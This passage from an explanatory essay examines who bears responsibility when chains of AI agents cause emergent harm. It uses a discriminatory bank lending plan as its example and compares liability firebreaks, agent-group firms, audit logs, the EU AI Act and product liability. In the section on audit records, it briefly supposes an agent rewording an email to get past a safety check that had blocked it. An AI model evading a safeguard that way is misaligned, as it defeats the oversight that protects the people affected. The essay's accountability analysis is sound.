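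The reviewers could also sincerely agree that the plan's combined effects are outside their project, and then nobody would check for discrimination. They can distribute only the duties that somebody has thought to list, so a standing item such as "effects of the pieces on one another" would help to cover harms that nobody had thought of.

Unequal power is another difficulty, because a junior reviewer may accept an unfair duty when a manager is in the room. This is one reason Doorn used anonymous voting. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, addresses the problem with a different idea from Rawls, asking what rules people would choose if they did not know which position they would hold. Someone who might turn out to be a young lieutenant would not accept all the blame for an autonomous weapon that other people had designed, tested and bought,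 but would not let the lieutenant off entirely either, because they might turn out to be the manufacturer.

Smith also separates the ways of holding people to account. The manufacturer might compensate the victims, for example, while the commander's career suffers and other people face criminal charges. He does not settle who should finally bear which consequences, but his approach guards against crumple zones better than a rule that looks for one culprit. Someone who might turn out to be the bank's lending director would refuse to answer for a plan they had seen only in summary.

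If an orchestrator agent divides the work, the people who configure it would have to agree beforehand on the duties for a whole class of tasks and write them into its instructions.

### Firebreaks in a chain of delegation

Contracts between companies usually settle who pays for a subcontractor's mistake. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the same approach to AI agents. Suppose agent A gives work to agent B, which passes part of it to agent C. If C's mistake causes A a loss, B is still liable to A, and B can then claim from C. B must also check C's work and send A signed evidence that it did.

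This becomes difficult in a long chain. A user cannot reasonably inspect the work of an agent six steps away, and responsibility may become hard to trace. The three Google DeepMind researchers therefore propose liability firebreaks, named after the strips of cleared land that stop forest fires. An agent at a firebreak must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. Firebreaks would be stricter for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database.

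An AI agent cannot be sued and has no money, so the first option needs backing from a company, an insurer or a deposit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put up a financial bond before they start work. The duty then rests on somebody who could lose money. This matters because, in one experiment, warning a principal agent that it would be held responsible for its subordinate made a pair of DeepSeek agents safer but not a pair of GPT-5 agents.

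Liability gives companies a reason to look for harm, but they may still underestimate a harm that appears only when the separate pieces of work are combined. For example, if a task has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a €50,000 loss, accepting liability for it costs €50 on average. A company that earns €5 from the task will want to reduce the risk, charge more or refuse. But if it wrongly thinks the chance is one in 100,000, it will expect to lose only 50 cents and accept without further checks.

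The second option can overload the person at the top. If an orchestrator hands work to ten agents, and each agent hands work to ten more for two further levels, there are 1,110 handoffs. A person who spent one minute on each request for authority would need 18.5 hours. Tomašev and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead people to approve without thinking, and that people can end up in the chain merely to absorb liability. They recommend interrupting people mainly when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. However, the bank's four pieces would each have looked routine, so nothing would have prompted a request.

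A firebreak covers emergent harm only if it is placed at the step where the pieces are combined and the agent there accepts liability for the result, even if nobody broke a contract. If the bank's plan instead had a firebreak on each of its four branches, four companies could each accept liability for everything below them, and none would be liable for the combination. Ordinary contract claims might fail too, because each piece met its specification.

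### Treating a group of agents as a firm

A related proposal is to make the whole group of agents liable. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that corporate law already treats a firm as a single legal entity, so a victim can claim from the firm without finding out which employee caused the harm. They suggest creating similar legal and technical structures for groups of agents, but spend only a few sentences on the idea, within a broader plan for markets in which agents trade with one another, and do not work out the details.

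Other parts of that plan would help make it practical. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a verified legal owner. Agents doing high-risk work would put up money that they would lose if they acted maliciously or negligently. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents and could refuse to cover those without adequate safeguards.

Unlike a firm, which has a registered name, assets and directors, a group of agents might come together from five companies for one afternoon and then disband. Someone would have to decide which agents belonged to the group, including whether to count an agent that supplied one minor fact. The group would also need enough money to compensate anyone it harmed. If it had deposited €100,000 and caused €5 million of harm, the victims would recover only 2% of their losses unless they could also claim from the owners. Owners might set up poorly funded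 groups to do their riskiest work, which is the kind of evasion Philip Pettit warned about.

The firm model addresses Elish's warning fairly well, because victims do not have to single out an employee. However, a company can still pay the victims and then dismiss whoever was closest to the failure. The model also encourages checking only if someone who runs the group stands to lose from a claim. Directors and owners of an ordinary firm do, but a temporary group of agents might have nobody in that position.

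The firm model would change very little for the lending plan, because the bank is already a firm and can already be liable for discrimination.

### Records that lead back to a source

All these schemes require evidence about who did what. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe what the records would have to contain. In their example, a company's agent reads customer records, writes an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that it contained information the agent should not have disclosed. An investigator would need five things:

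- **The action.** An entry showing that the agent searched a database is of little use without the search terms and the results.
- **The circumstances.** A safety check might have blocked an earlier version of the email, and the agent might have reworded it to get it through.
- **A way to check the rules.** If a person must approve every external email but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied.
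- **The chain of responsibility.** This runs from the user through every agent and tool that contributed.
- **Protection against tampering.** Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that changing an old entry creates a detectable mismatch. A digital signature lets outsiders check the record for themselves.

Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish an "Auditability Card" stating how well their system meets each of these needs and what happens if the logs are missing. They also tested a program that checks and records an agent's actions before they take effect. It typically added 8.3 milliseconds to each action, which is negligible next to the seconds a language model may take to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions.

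Investigators can sometimes recover evidence even without logs. In another test, each agent's writing contained a hidden statistical pattern, which researchers used to attribute 82% to 87% of the text to the correct agent in teams of four to six. In a harder test with all the agents' identifiers removed, the figure fell to between 22% and 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

Nian and colleagues obtained these results with their own tools and have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system. Their recording program identified the agent that took an action but only part of the chain that led to it, which is a serious gap when many agents divide the work. The program can also check only rules that a machine can apply, such as "a person must approve this email", so it cannot check a rule like "do not reveal anything that could identify the customer".

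Records would be more useful to the bank if it also had a rule about the whole plan. For example, the rule could forbid any lending plan from taking effect until someone had compared the prices that similar borrowers from different ethnic groups would pay. Software could block a plan that lacked this comparison, but it could not judge how well the comparison was done. The bank would also need data on ethnicity, or a reasonable way to estimate it, and privacy law restricts the use of such data.

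Detailed records can make a crumple zone worse, because the person who clicked "approve" may be the easiest human to find in them. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* adds that a record of a human decision cannot by itself show whether the review was thorough or a formality. It would be fairer to record what the reviewers could see and how long they had. An investigator at the bank would then know that the commissions reviewer never received the audience survey.

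### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives different duties to the organisations that make, supply and use AI. Its most detailed rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or help decide whom to hire.

| Role | Who has it | Main duties for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whoever puts the system on the market or into use under its own name | Manage risks, test and document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it |
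| Deployer | An organisation that uses the system in its work | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign people to oversee it |
| Importer or distributor | A company that brings the system into the EU or passes it on | Check that the provider has completed the required steps |
| Component supplier | A company whose tools or parts go into the system | Give the provider the information and technical access it needs, under a written agreement |

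These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in credit assessment. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the same dates.

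The Act addresses the problem of many hands by making the provider responsible for the whole system. A company cannot avoid that role simply by buying the parts elsewhere. If a bank assembles a high-risk system from other companies' agents and puts it into use under its own name, the bank can be both the provider and the deployer. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies one. This resembles the engineer-of-record rule, except that the duty falls on an organisation.

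The Act also helps to prevent crumple zones. A deployer must assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider must design the system so that these people can understand its limits and decide not to use its output. But someone can have all of this for one system and still know nothing about decisions elsewhere in the organisation. A reviewer who fully understood the bank's pricing software would not learn from it which branches were closing.

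The lending plan would probably fall outside the high-risk rules because the AI system in the example writes a business plan and does not assess any individual's creditworthiness. If the bank used a separate AI system to evaluate applicants, it would have to assess that system's likely effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. That assessment might lead someone to ask which groups would pay more, but it would concern the credit system, so it could easily miss the effects of the advertising and the branch closures.

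### Joint liability for defective products

Victims can seek compensation for some harms under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, whereas the AI Act gives them no general right to compensation. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

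Companies that are liable for the same harm are jointly liable. Suppose a care robot injures a resident, causing €90,000 of damage, and both the robot's manufacturer and the supplier of its navigation software are liable. The resident can claim the full €90,000 from either company, which can then try to recover a share from the other. If the software supplier has gone bankrupt, the manufacturer bears the whole cost and the resident is still compensated.

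The directive also helps victims who cannot find out how a complicated product works. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

For emergent harm, joint liability may matter less than the liability of whoever built the whole product. A component's manufacturer has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the larger product. If two sound components are dangerous only together, both manufacturers may therefore escape liability, while the company that combined the components remains liable. That company is usually best placed to test the combination. But it may have its own defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available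 at the time, although countries can limit this defence.

The directive is unlikely to leave an employee taking the blame in court, because victims claim from businesses. Its main weakness for the lending plan is that it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. The borrowers would have to rely on other laws, such as EU rules on racial equality, which prohibit practices that look neutral but put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough justification. A claim under those rules would be against the bank.

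### The lending plan under each scheme

The table applies each scheme to the bank's plan as it stood before anyone had noticed the discrimination.

| Scheme | Who would be named | Could they have seen the harm? | Would the duty have changed what was checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorn's procedure | Whoever the participants chose | Yes, if they had access to all four pieces | Only if combined effects were on the list |
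| Firebreak on each branch | The company behind each piece | No | Probably not |
| Firebreak at the combining step | The company that assembled the plan, or the person it asked for authority | The company could, by testing the plan; the person probably could not | Perhaps, if the company suspected a costly harm |
| Firm model | The bank | Yes, by combining its own data | Probably not, since the bank was already liable |
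| Traceable records | The four reviewers and whoever set the task | Not from what each was shown | Only if a rule required a test of the whole plan |
| EU AI Act | Probably nobody, because the plan is not a high-risk use | – | No |
| Product Liability Directive | Nobody, because it does not cover this harm | – | No |

The bank does better in the third column than any of its reviewers because it had all the relevant data, though spread across several departments. Making the bank liable would compensate the borrowers, but the bank would still have to assign an employee to compare prices between ethnic groups.

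The lending director is the obvious candidate, and could easily become a crumple zone. To prevent this, the bank could give the director access to all four pieces, staff to run the price comparison, and the right to refuse to sign until the staff finish it. It could also give a second person the same access and power to stop the plan, as in k-oversight.
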